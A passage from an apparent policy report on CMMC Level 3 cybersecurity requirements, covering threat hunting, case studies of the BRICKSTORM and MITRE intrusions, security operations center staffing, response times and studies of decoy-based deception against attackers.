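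Refreshing a system from a trusted copy doesn't cancel a stolen password or repair the flaw that let the intruder in. If the copy contains a malicious update, refreshing reinstalls the malicious code. NIST also warns against refreshing so often that the system becomes unstable.

**Dual authorisation (3.1.1e).** The intruder might move from the engineer's laptop to an administrator's account and try to change the boundary device's rules to let drawings out. Under Level 3, that one account may be enough to make the change. Dual authorisation would require a second qualified person to approve it. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. The safeguard fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if the intruder controls the system that enforces the approval.

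NIST mentions dual authorisation in its notes on two requirements that the Department kept. One note says organisations may want dual authorisation for changes to the repository, and the other includes it in the virtual desktop example in the table above. These notes are only informational, so a Level 3 contractor does not have to follow them.

The other three omissions would have helped in narrower ways:

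- **Automated password management (3.5.2e).** An intruder who finds a router's shared password in one administrator's notes could change how traffic moves between the two networks, and the router's logs wouldn't show whose copy leaked. A password manager lends each administrator a temporary password, records who used it and then changes it. The manager becomes a target itself, so NIST advises protecting it with measures such as multifactor authentication.
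- **Removal of old CUI (3.14.5e).** An intruder who reaches the design server may find drawings from every project the company has ever done. Regular reviews would remove the ones it no longer needs and move others to offline storage. This wouldn't keep the intruder out, but there would be less to steal.
- **Verification of correctness (3.14.7e).** A signature shows that software is unaltered, but unaltered software can still contain a dangerous mistake. This requirement would have had the contractor check that critical components work correctly. NIST's most rigorous example is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has certain properties. In 2021 it considered this practical only for very limited uses, such as cryptographic protocols, so the requirement might have covered few of the programs in the example.

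### The gateway and the administrators

NIST says that SP 800-172 gives no guidance on the attack scenarios that would justify its requirements, so any ranking of the remaining weak points has to be based on how the controls work. Two weak points stand out because many other controls depend on them.

The VPN gateway has to face the internet to check everyone's certificate. If it contains a flaw that works before login, an intruder can take it over without an engineer's password, certificate or laptop. The contractor can verify that the gateway's software is genuine, but genuine software may still contain the flaw. If defenders don't know about the flaw, automatic alerts may not help either. The Department of Defense's guide says these alerts generally don't go off during such attacks, and it relies on threat hunters to search the logs afterwards.

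Isolation can still contain the damage if the gateway leads only to the office network, because the intruder then has another boundary to cross. But if the company uses the same device to separate the office and design networks, one flaw may let the intruder into both. The wording of 3.13.4e does not rule out that arrangement.

The administrators are the other weak point. Whoever manages the certificates can issue one to an intruder's computer, which then counts as a company machine, and whoever manages the repository can change which software is approved. An intruder can get these powers through a disloyal administrator or by stealing an administrator's account. Level 3 contractors can restrict these accounts, log their use and divide duties among several people. In a small company, however, the same two or three people may manage the certificates, the repository and the boundary devices,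 so an intruder with one of their accounts could undo most of the controls described here.

### Segmentation and access in Revision 3

The May 2026 edition of SP 800-172 adds requirements on access control and network segmentation, which put more emphasis on an intruder who is already inside. In the 2021 edition's definition of an APT, the adversary establishes a foothold. The 2025 draft by Ross and colleagues added that the adversary extends its footholds and tries to avoid detection.

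In the missile example, the intruder extends the foothold by moving from the engineer's laptop to the drawings. The draft's separate requirement for dual authorisation of system changes would make that step harder for an intruder with one administrator's account. Ross and colleagues also made the requirements more specific to remove ambiguity. Level 3 keeps the older wording, so the contractor still largely decides how strong the barrier between the laptop and the drawings is.

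## How does threat hunting work as a certifiable requirement?

Level 3 relies on threat hunters to find intruders who set off no alert, such as one who enters through an unknown flaw in a VPN gateway. The level requires hunts (3.11.2e), threat intelligence to guide them (3.11.1e and 3.14.6e), and automation and analytics to support the analysts (3.11.3e). It sets no standard for how many intruders the hunters should find, or how soon.

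### How hunting differs from handling alerts

Alert handling begins with software that compares network activity with stored rules. When something matches, an analyst decides whether it is an attack. Analysts don't look at an intruder's behaviour if it matches none of the rules.

Threat hunters start without an alert. They assume an intruder is already inside, work out what traces the intruder would have left, and search for them. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025), a paper on measuring network traffic, cites two definitions from earlier work. One defines hunting as iterative research that expert analysts carry out within a limited time. The other distinguishes hunting from detection and response because hunters look for adversaries nobody has discovered yet.

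The time limit matters because a search for an undiscovered intruder has no natural end. Hunters can't examine every log, but intelligence about a particular attacker can help them decide where to look first.

### A hunt for one group

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a group Google's investigators call UNC5221 and suspect of links to China. The group installs a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on appliances such as VPN gateways and on the servers that run virtual machines. Standard security software doesn't run on most of this equipment. On average, the intruders went undetected for 393 days.

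Suppose the hunters at the missile company read this account and form a testable hypothesis that an intruder has put a backdoor on one of the company's appliances and controls it over the internet. If so, that appliance must be communicating with a computer it has no business reason to contact.

Next the hunters choose which logs to search. The appliance's own logs may be missing or altered, because the group uses scripts to hide how it got in. But the firewall keeps a separate record of connections, and other servers record which internet names each machine looks up. The hunters also need a list of every appliance and its management address, which administrators use to control it. Level 3's automated inventory should provide this list, but Yoder and colleagues recommend also scanning the network for forgotten equipment.

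The query returns every outbound connection from those management addresses, except connections to destinations the manufacturers own. Appliances normally contact the internet from these addresses only for updates and crash reports, so the list should be short.

Suppose the hunters find the VPN gateway contacting a cloud service every few hours. A technician may have configured that for a good reason, so they look for a second trace by checking whether the gateway has logged in to any Windows computers. A gateway may legitimately use a known service account to look up staff in the company directory, but it shouldn't log in to an engineer's desktop.

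They also check whether anyone has copied the domain controller, the server that holds the staff's password data. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, an intruder started copying a domain controller at 03:37 and began deleting the copy 28 minutes later. The attacking group reads a copy's files from outside without ever switching the copy on, so the security software installed on it never runs.

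If the evidence holds up, the hunters pass the case to the incident response team and write a detection rule that automatically raises an alert when the same pattern reappears. One rule published with the BRICKSTORM research flags an unidentified device that, within 24 hours, contacts both a service that hosts web applications and at least three addresses that offer encrypted name lookups. The intruder can change the pattern, so someone has to keep the rule up to date.

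### What Level 3 requires

Under 3.11.2e, a contractor must hunt "on an on-going aperiodic basis or when indications warrant". The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide* divides the requirement into four statements that an assessor must find true:

- The contractor has defined which systems it will search.
- It has identified indicators of compromise, which are traces that an intrusion leaves behind.
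- It conducts hunts to search its systems for those indicators.
- It conducts hunts to "detect, track, and disrupt threats that evade existing controls".

The guide explains "on-going aperiodic" as activity that happens repeatedly without an identifiable pattern. Automated log collection, analysis and alerts make up the ongoing part, and people hunt as needed or as planned. The guide therefore treats automated alerting as part of hunting, although NIST's discussion, which it reprints, contrasts hunting with log-analysis systems and other traditional protections. Under the guide's explanation, a contractor could run its automated tools all year and have analysts hunt only a few times.

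Read literally, the "or" lets a contractor wait for some sign of trouble before hunting at all, which would defeat much of the purpose. The guide treats hunting as ongoing, but its explanatory notes don't have the force of law.

Two requirements cover the threat intelligence that hunters use. Under 3.11.1e, a contractor must use threat intelligence in the risk assessment that guides its hunts. It must draw on open or commercial sources and anything the Department provides, and a single source isn't enough. Requirement 3.14.6e covers more immediate information, such as an attacker's internet addresses and the countermeasures that have worked. Government sources can be especially valuable here because qualified contractors can receive unclassified indicators derived from classified information.

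Requirement 3.11.3e mentions predicting risks but doesn't require a contractor to forecast attacks accurately. An assessor checks that the contractor has identified its analytics tools and analysts, and that the analysts use the tools. In the guide's example, software opens email links and attachments in an isolated environment before delivery and recommends quarantining any that show harmful behavior. This filtering is useful but involves little prediction. The guide warns that owning such tools isn't an advanced capability by itself, and that the security team must think critically about the results.

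### Two contractors who could both pass

An assessor can examine written procedures, past hunt results and system logs, interview the hunters, and test the tools. In its guide, the Department suggests asking whether the contractor has a hunting method, named and qualified staff, a list of trusted intelligence sources, and approved documents for any systems it excludes from hunts, and whether hunters combine several events to spot suspicious behaviour.

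Consider two invented contractors. Both have two trained analysts, written procedures and several intelligence subscriptions.

| What the assessor checks | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems searched | Staff computers and file servers; an approved document excludes appliances because they can't run the monitoring software | The same machines, plus appliances and virtualisation servers, using logs from the equipment around them |
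| Indicators identified | Known malicious files and internet addresses | The same, plus behaviours such as a gateway logging in to a desktop |
| Hunts in the past year | Six, at irregular times, when new lists of indicators arrived | Six, at irregular times, each testing a hypothesis about how a particular group works |
| Threats that evaded other controls | Found and removed malware that the antivirus software had missed | Investigated an unexplained login and traced it to a forgotten test account |

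Contractor A may have the more impressive file because its hunters caught something, but they would probably miss UNC5221. Yoder and colleagues found that the group did not reuse malware samples or control addresses across victims, so a list compiled from earlier victims is unlikely to match anything. The backdoor would also be on equipment that Contractor A doesn't search. Contractor B could still miss it, but its hunters would be searching the right machines for behaviour that the group has repeated.

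A demanding assessor might reject Contractor A's exclusion of appliances or ask how it would notice an intruder who used new malware, but the four statements don't require either. The guide's example of a successful hunt also resembles Contractor A's approach. The Department sends indicators from a recent attack, the hunters search for them, and they find a match from three days earlier in the logs of a human resources system.

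### The intrusion into MITRE's research network

MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. In January 2024 a state-backed intruder entered NERVE, an unclassified network that MITRE uses for research and prototyping. Crumpton and Clancy (2024) say in *Infiltrating Defenses* that the intruder's behaviour aligns with that of UNC5221.

The intruder used two previously unknown flaws in MITRE's Ivanti VPN gateway to get past multifactor authentication. It then used a stolen administrator account to move into the VMware system that ran the network's virtual machines. By 5 January it was manipulating virtual machines and trying to enable remote logins. On 7 January it installed BRICKSTORM and a second backdoor.

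It also created its own virtual machines directly on the underlying servers, bypassing the central management console. These machines could communicate with both the internet and the network's main administrative zones. They did not appear in the console's inventory, the servers' web interface or even some of their command-line tools, so an administrator who checked the console for unfamiliar machines would not have found them.

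A hunt would have had to compare the virtual machines registered with each server against those actually running on it. A machine that is running but not registered needs an explanation. Crumpton and Clancy also recommend searching for unexpected remote logins to the servers and for changes to the servers' startup script, which the intruder used to relaunch its hidden machines after a restart. None of these searches requires knowing the intruder's internet address or the hash of its malware.

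According to the same account, the most effective defense against that last technique is secure boot, which checks a server's software as it starts. Level 3 requires this kind of check under 3.14.1e, but only for critical or essential software. A contractor that didn't classify its virtualisation servers that way could have remained exposed.

MITRE (2024) disclosed the intrusion on 19 April, after it noticed suspicious activity. Its announcement doesn't say when it noticed, so we know only that the intruder went unseen for at most about three and a half months. MITRE had taken every action that the gateway's manufacturer and the government recommended, which its chief technology officer called "clearly not enough". Flaws in an internet-facing gateway are a good example of "indications" that warrant a hunt, and this hunt needed to include the systems that the gateway led to.

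### Does hunting find intruders?

Threat hunting sometimes works. Yoder and colleagues know of multiple organisations that found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for patterns in its code. These patterns are looser than a hash, so they can match a new version of the malware. There is no count of organisations that scanned and missed it, so the success rate is unknown.

When hunters find nothing on a live network, researchers can't tell whether the network is clean or the hunters missed an intruder. They therefore usually test hunting methods on recorded attacks, where they know what there is to find.

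*ProHunter* (2026) tests software that uses a record of which programs started other programs, opened files or contacted internet addresses. The software turns part of this record into a graph and compares it with a graph built from a written threat report. Starting from indicators in the reports, it matched the attacks to the right reports across 28 cases in six datasets. This result is encouraging for hunts guided by good intelligence, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would perform against an attack that nobody has described or on a network with incomplete logs.

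*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, finds that studies report high detection performance but disagree about which approaches are best. The review argues that differences in data, preparation and tuning explain this disagreement better than the algorithms do. It is unclear whether the methods work as well against unseen attacks or when records are missing. The Department therefore has little basis for assuming that a contractor's hunting program, even one that follows good practice, will find a state intruder.

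### How AI is changing hunts

AI models can do some of the preparation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system by Schwartz and colleagues that turns threat reports into candidate detection rules with 92% precision (the share of its results that are correct) and 98% recall (the share of the correct answers that it finds). A small contractor could use such a tool to turn a new report into searches the same day, instead of waiting for a specialist.

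Open-ended hunting was much harder for the models available in early 2026. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing traces of real attack procedures. The models had to write their own queries and report the exact times of malicious events, without hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every tactic, or type of attacker goal, such as stealing passwords. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

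MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives the same model an average success of 46%, still below the pass mark. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a version of the test in which each of 11 models received a threat briefing. The briefing and a different way of averaging the scores could each explain part of the gap. Kumar is also chief executive of Simbian, a security company that may benefit from showing that general-purpose models aren't enough. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in the test, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI hunters can do now.

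A model that finds only 3.8% of malicious events may still help hunters, since they need only one good lead. If an intrusion left 100 malicious events and the model had an independent 3.8% chance of finding each, it would find at least one about 98% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent. MSSP Alert reports that every model missed entire categories of attack, so an intruder who used only those categories could escape detection completely. Hunters would also have to separate the good lead from any false ones.

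Attackers also use AI. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an intruder who used AI agents to do weeks of work in less than a day. Analysts who hunt every two months would probably find such an intrusion long after the data was stolen. They could still discover the theft and remove any backdoor, but stopping the theft would depend on automatic detection and how fast the security operations center responds.

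Hunters may have new traces to look for, however. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which AI agents used standard tools but left distinctive signs of how they operated. Hunters could search for those signs even when each tool looks harmless.

Employees' ordinary use of AI also produces more alerts. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), alerts related to AI use rose 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise. Where the same few people handle alerts and hunt for threats, a rise like that could leave little time for hunting. This is a practical argument for 3.11.3e, because automation that reliably dismisses false alarms would free analysts to look for threats the rules miss.

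### How a certification could measure hunting

NIST wants hunting to "measurably improve the speed and accuracy" of a contractor's responses, but Level 3 doesn't specify how to measure this. The closest requirement is 3.11.5e, which has contractors assess how effective their security solutions are. Contractors choose how to do the assessment, and they can satisfy the requirement by reviewing new threats and current settings, without testing their hunters.

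**Coverage of known techniques.** A contractor could take the ATT&CK techniques that relevant groups use and count those for which it has suitable logs and a working query. This would reveal Contractor A's blind spot on appliances. In a cruder version in the Department's guide, a company compares five hunting products by counting the indicators each can monitor. But a count of techniques can mislead. A contractor might claim to cover ATT&CK's entry for hiding activity inside a virtual machine because it can find such machines on staff laptops, yet still miss those on its servers, where MITRE's intruder put them.

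In a seeded test, a tester plants harmless traces of an attack and sees whether the hunters find them. For example, the tester could start an unregistered virtual machine that contains no malware. The guide already suggests that contractors check whether they can find sample indicators on sample machines, but finding a known file is much easier than finding an unannounced intruder. An assessor could make the test harder by imitating an attacker's behaviour and not giving the hunters a list of indicators to look for.

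A test with only a few planted attacks wouldn't prove much. If hunters found all of five independent planted attacks, their true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would have to find 29 out of 29 to show a rate of at least 90%. Even that result would apply only to attacks like the planted ones, and a state intruder may use a method the tester hasn't thought of.

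**Time to detection** is the time between an intruder's first action and its discovery. It matters to the Department because it limits how much an intruder can steal, but figures from real intrusions leave out undetected intruders. The starting point can also be uncertain. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, the victims had already deleted the logs from the time of the break-in. Level 3's hunting requirements don't specify how long contractors must keep logs.

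A seeded test avoids both problems, because the tester knows when the activity began and whether the hunters missed it. Level 3 contractors already have to conduct regular penetration tests. If they didn't warn the hunters, they could record whether the hunters noticed the testers, on which machine, and after how many hours. An assessor could then compare the results across contractors, if the tests were similarly difficult.

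## What must the security operations center and the incident response team be able to do?

A security operations center (SOC) monitors a contractor's systems and works out which alerts matter. The cyber incident response team takes over when an alert is a real intrusion. Level 3 requires a SOC that operates around the clock (3.6.1e) and a response team that the contractor can deploy within 24 hours (3.6.2e). Contractors can't postpone either requirement until after certification.

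### What each must contain

NIST expects a security operations center (SOC) to have security analysts, incident responders and engineers, with tools for monitoring, scanning and forensics. The staff work from records produced by firewalls, routers and software agents on individual computers. An attack may look harmless in any one of these records, so the SOC has to combine them.

An assessor has to establish only that the contractor has set up a SOC, operates it 24 hours a day, and maintains it. NIST's list of staff and tools is explanatory. The requirement sets no minimum number of analysts or time limit for looking at an alert.

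The response team is more specialised than the SOC, though it can be part of it. NIST's examples of members are forensic analysts, malicious code analysts, systems security engineers and real-time operations staff. They should have their equipment ready and know how to preserve evidence. By NIST's labels, both the SOC and the response team should shorten an attack and reduce the damage, but only the response team should also contain and remove the intruder.

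The Department of Defense's guide allows the team to deploy through a remote connection that gives the same control as sitting at the keyboard. But if the contractor has physically isolated its design network, someone has to travel to it, so the strongest form of isolation can also slow the response.

### One alert, step by step

At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, an engineer's laptop at the missile company contacts an internet address that attackers used last month. The monitoring software finds the address on its list and pages the analysts on call. In the guide's example of an on-call SOC, company policy requires two analysts to connect within 15 minutes.

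The first analyst triages the alert, which means deciding whether it is an attack and how urgent it is. She checks which program made the connection, whether the engineer is working, and whether other machines have contacted the same address. The engineer is asleep, and the connection came from a scripting tool. The analyst passes the case to a more senior colleague, who finds that the laptop has been opening files on the design server.

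The SOC now hands over to the response team, whose leader has to decide how to contain the intruder. Disconnecting the laptop stops the copying but alerts the intruder, who may then erase the traces if they have a second foothold. Waiting to find other footholds risks losing more drawings. The guide doesn't help with this choice. In its example, a team investigating a corrupted website finds that the attack ended when it crashed the site, so there was nothing left to contain.

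If the leader decides to isolate the laptop, an administrator blocks its connections but leaves it switched on, because some malicious code exists only in memory and would be lost if the laptop were turned off. A forensic analyst copies the memory and then the disk, calculates a hash of each copy, and starts a chain-of-custody log of everyone who handles them, so that law enforcement or counterintelligence can rely on the evidence later. A malicious code analyst works out what the program did, and the SOC searches other machines for the same traces.

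The team leader briefs the company's security chief. A standard contract clause requires the company to report such an incident to the Department within 72 hours of discovering it (Bonnie, 2026, *NIST 800-171 Incident Response Controls in GCC High*). Administrators rebuild the laptop from the trusted repository, and the response team writes an after-action report.

Level 2 already requires much of this. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* reproduces the basic requirement for incident handling, which covers preparation, detection, analysis, containment, recovery and user response. Level 3 mostly requires a faster response, whereas a Level 2 contractor could leave a Sunday alert until Monday morning.

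### How many people one seat takes

Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time analysts. Each nominally works 2,080 hours a year, but three weeks of leave, 11 public holidays, a week of sickness and two weeks of training take up 328 of them. That leaves 1,752 hours, or about 34 a week.

Those five keep one analyst on duty at a time, with no overlap between shifts and no cover when somebody resigns. Keeping two on duty, so that one can investigate while the other keeps watching, takes ten people. If the missile company has 60 employees, keeping even one analyst on duty would occupy one in 12 of them, not counting any forensic specialists.

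The requirement is much cheaper to meet because the Department allows remote and on-call staff. The guide's example is a medium-sized organisation whose SOC operates 12 hours a day, five days a week, or 36% of the week. It keeps few people on active duty, puts outside consultants on call and relies on automation to alert them, rather than nearly tripling its shifts. If six people took weekly turns in pairs, each would be on call one week in three.

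The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody looks at anything at night unless the software raises an alert. If a laptop behaves oddly in a way that no rule covers, there is no analyst on shift who might notice. The guide suggests that assessors ask what triggers a call to the on-call staff and whether there are enough trained people, but it doesn't give a number.

### Hiring a provider

NIST and the Department both accept an outside company as the SOC, which is probably the realistic choice for a 60-person contractor. If a provider employs 20 analysts, enough to fill four seats, and serves 40 clients, each client pays for half an analyst and gets a tenth of a seat.

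That works as long as clients have emergencies at different times. A state group that finds a flaw in a popular VPN gateway may attack many contractors in the same week, and all of them would need the same few analysts. Level 3 doesn't limit how many clients an analyst may watch.

A contractor's assessment will normally cover an outsourced SOC. Under the text in the eCFR, a provider's services are included if it holds security protection data, such as logs, configuration data and passwords, and a provider that monitors a network will normally hold its logs. The government assessors check those services against every Level 3 requirement relevant to what the provider does, and may check the basic requirements too. A contractor could therefore fail because of its provider's weaknesses.

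The contractor must describe its relationship with the provider in its system security plan, and a separate customer responsibility matrix sets out who does what. A provider can also choose to get its own CMMC certification, which reduces its work in each client's assessment.

Collecting evidence can complicate this. The copy of the engineer's disk probably contains drawings, so a provider that takes it away holds CUI as well as logs. A cloud provider would then have to meet FedRAMP, the government's separate security rules for cloud services. For any other provider, the services that handle the CUI become part of the contractor's assessment as more than security tools. A contractor would do well to settle this before an incident, for instance by having the provider's forensic analysts work only on the contractor's equipment.

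### Is 24 hours fast enough?

Companies that sell security services publish yearly figures from their own cases. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another, but only for financially motivated attackers (CyberScoop, 2026). Unit 42, the incident response business of Palo Alto Networks, studied more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries (SecurityBrief Asia, 2026), and the attackers it describes include state-aligned groups (KBI.Media, 2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, a Google company that works on both criminal and espionage cases.

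| Source of cases | Measure | Result for 2025 | State attackers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Average breakout time | 29 minutes (fastest: 27 seconds) | No |
| Unit 42 | First access to data theft, in the fastest intrusions | 72 minutes | Yes, alongside criminals |
| Mandiant | Median time undetected, all cases | 14 days | Yes, alongside criminals |
| Mandiant | Median time undetected, espionage cases | 122 days | Yes |

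A team that arrives after 24 hours is far too late against criminals, whose average breakout time is 29 minutes. Even the 15-minute policy in the Department's guide uses up half of that time. Some criminals break in only to pass their access to another group, and Kutscher puts the median time for that hand-off at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Google Cloud calls human-speed triage obsolete against such attacks.

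Only automatic containment could respond fast enough. Level 3 requires contractors to remove or quarantine misconfigured and unauthorised components, but it doesn't require software that isolates an approved laptop that starts behaving strangely.

The 24-hour deployment limit matters much less against spies, who are the reason for Level 3. The median espionage intruder goes unnoticed for 122 days, so cutting deployment time from 24 hours to one would shorten the time between break-in and response by less than 1%. However, time undetected doesn't measure how soon the theft happened, and some spies may move as fast as criminals and steal the drawings on the first day. CrowdStrike's breakout figure doesn't show whether they do, because it excludes state groups.

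Detection shows some signs of progress. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. The overall median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14 over the same period, but Mandiant (2026) attributes this largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. The rise may reflect the mix of cases more than any decline in SOC performance.

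A SOC that finds a spy late may also have deleted the logs it needs. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard retention period. In the median espionage case, a contractor that kept its logs that long would have lost those from the first month of the intrusion, including the record of how the intruder got in.

### What AI does to these times

CrowdStrike reports that breakouts were 65% faster than in 2024 and attributes the increase to AI. It also reports that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89%. One of them, the Russia-linked group Fancy Bear, used malware that relied on a language model to automate reconnaissance and document collection, the steps between breaking in and stealing something. The examples are evidence that states use AI this way, but the 89% figure measures activity, not speed, and CrowdStrike's summary doesn't compare the breakout times of attackers with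 and without AI.

Kutscher is more cautious. Mandiant's investigators saw malware query language models to avoid detection, but they don't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. They think most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and systemic failures.

Newer evidence suggests that defenders have less time. In a second report, published in August, CrowdStrike (2026) found that China-linked groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of somebody publishing working attack code. The report covers the 12 months to 30 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), and for the first time counts automated attacks as well as those with a person at the keyboard, so its totals are hard to compare with earlier years. The 2026 intruder whose AI agents breached a company network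 in 10 hours would have finished before a response team that took its full 24 hours to respond had started. AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the figures in the table probably understate how fast a well-equipped intruder can now move.

### The monitoring that Level 3 leaves out

In the Sunday example, the software raised an alert that woke the on-call analysts because the intruder's address was on a list. If the intruder had used a new address, the software might not have alerted them.

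Requirement 3.14.2e, which the Department did not adopt, would address this case by requiring contractors to monitor their systems continuously for anomalous or suspicious behaviour. NIST's examples include large file transfers, connections that stay open for a long time, unusual protocols, and attempts to reach information from unexpected locations. Comparing the laptop's activity with its past activity would show that it had never before opened hundreds of drawings at two in the morning. NIST also suggests combining computer records with physical ones. If someone logs in to an engineer's account at her desk while the door records show that she hasn't entered the building, either a record is wrong or somebody else is using her account.

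Two related basic requirements, listed in ND-ISAC's *CMMC Resources*, still apply to Level 3 contractors. They must monitor systems and traffic for attacks and signs of attacks, and they must identify unauthorised use. A strict assessor might expect some anomaly detection for either requirement, but a contractor could plausibly meet both with rules that recognise known attacks. Such rules are weakest against an intruder who logs in with a real account and uses the tools already on the machine.

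The Department may have had practical reasons for the omission. Anomaly monitoring produces false alarms. If software checks 2,000 logins a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, the SOC receives 20 false alarms daily, some of them at night. The software can also miss a patient intruder who copies a few files during office hours, or one who was already inside when it learned what normal activity looked like.

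Even so, Kutscher recommends that defenders move from fixed lists of indicators to detecting unusual behaviour, because attackers change their infrastructure quickly and write custom malware that runs only in memory. Many commercial monitoring products can detect such behaviour, and a good SOC will use this feature. Threat hunters may look for anomalies too, but only from time to time. Because Level 3 omits 3.14.2e, a contractor whose on-call SOC relies entirely on known indicators can reasonably argue that it meets Level 3.

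## Do deception and unpredictability hinder a skilled intruder?

In day-long experiments, decoys slowed skilled attackers and revealed their presence. There is much less evidence for the other three ways of disorienting an intruder: mixing technologies, changing things unpredictably and moving data around. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 has a requirement for each of the four, but CMMC Level 3 omits them all.

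### What the four requirements involve

**Diversity (3.13.1e)** means using different products so that one flaw doesn't give an intruder access to everything. Ross and colleagues suggest running one vendor's VPN inside another's. If an intruder has an independent 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each product, the chance of getting through both is 1%. But if the missile company put the two gateways side by side, with either one leading to its network, the intruder would need a flaw in only one of them, and the chance would rise to 19%.

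To meet the requirement for unpredictable changes (3.13.2e), the company could vary how long a login stays valid. An intruder who steals an engineer's session wouldn't know whether it will last ten minutes or eight hours. The company could also run its security scans at irregular times, so the intruder can't learn the schedule and stay inactive during them.

Under the relocation requirement (3.13.5e), the company could move the drawings to a different virtual server every night, so that a map of the network that an intruder made last week would lead to the wrong machine. It could also split each drawing across several servers, so that an intruder who reached one of them would get only a fragment. Relocation does less against an intruder who controls an engineer's account, because the system has to connect that account to the current location of the engineer's files.

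Deception (3.13.3e) covers the widest range of methods. The company could set up a decoy server that looks like a design archive but does no real work. It could leave a false document there that sends the company a signal when opened, although this won't work if the thief opens it on an offline computer. It could also plant a credential, such as an administrator's password in an old script, for an account that gives access to nothing and raises an alert when anyone tries to use it.

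### Why a planted credential raises few false alarms

Honest employees have no reason to use a planted credential, so an alert that someone has used one should rarely be false. This matters because intruders are rare, and even a small false-alarm rate among honest users can produce enough false alerts to hide the real ones.

In the earlier example, software checks 2,000 legitimate logins a day and wrongly flags 1% of them. Suppose an intruder also logs in at the missile company once a day on ten days of the year, and the software flags nine of those logins. Suppose too that the planted credential has only a 50% chance of tempting the intruder, and that an employee or a maintenance tool uses it by mistake once a year.

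| | Software that flags unusual logins | Planted credential |
|---|---|---|
| Expected real alerts in the year | 9 | 0.5 |
| Expected false alarms in the year | 7,300 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are real | About 1 in 800 | 1 in 3 |

The software is more likely to detect an intruder, but an alert from the decoy credential gives an analyst far more reason to investigate. The absence of an alert from the credential is much weaker evidence. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that it had an intruder, a year without an alert from the credential would lower that only to about 5%.

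The credential also has to be somewhere an intruder will look. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied domain controllers, so a false administrator account planted on one would be in their copy. Reading it would not trigger an alert, but trying to log in with it would.

### The Tularosa study

The best evidence on human attackers comes from an experiment with professional red teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their own networks. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Defense Department, describe the design in *The Tularosa Study*. The department later left deception out of Level 3. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results for 123 of the 139 participants.

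Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Participants played the role of an APT that already had a foothold and wanted information about valuable targets. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans much like real machines but could not be compromised. The researchers also warned some participants, whether or not their network had decoys, that there might be deception on it.

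The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens, network traffic and the participants' own reports. One measure was attacks using EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw they had left open on several machines.

| Group | People | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) | Successful exploits reported (average) | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 | 9 |
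| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 | 2 |

When participants in the groups with decoys directed a command at a particular machine, it was a decoy 52% of the time. Half the machines were decoys, so the participants did about as well as if they had chosen at random. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy machine).

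The decoys still worked on participants who had been warned about them. Warned participants encountered their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Warning participants when there were no decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some blamed their failures on traps that didn't exist.

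Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warned group had made less progress, but it could also mean that the warning helped people avoid the decoys.

The statistics are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The researchers left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, and several of the published ones only just pass the usual 0.05 threshold, so some may be due to chance. Two of the printed p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large if decoys had no effect) are too small for the test statistics beside them, though the correct values, both about 0.03, would still pass. The result on stolen files, which matters most to the Department, narrowly misses the threshold at 0.055, but the researchers call it significant in their discussion. Still,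 most of the measures show differences in the same direction, from choosing a target to taking files.

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. A single packet sent to a decoy was enough to raise an alert, so an ordinary network scan would trigger one, but a spy who moves between machines with stolen accounts may never run such a scan. The simulated network had no ordinary staff, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. The participants also had only one day and faced no consequences if they were detected, whereas a state group may have months and will want to stay hidden.

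In a second experiment, *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues tested a different kind of deception by having the attacked computer return false answers to certain commands. Fewer participants in the deceived group completed a data theft than in the group without deception, and those who did took longer. None of them knew about the deception, so the study doesn't show whether warning attackers about it matters.

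### Decoys against AI attackers

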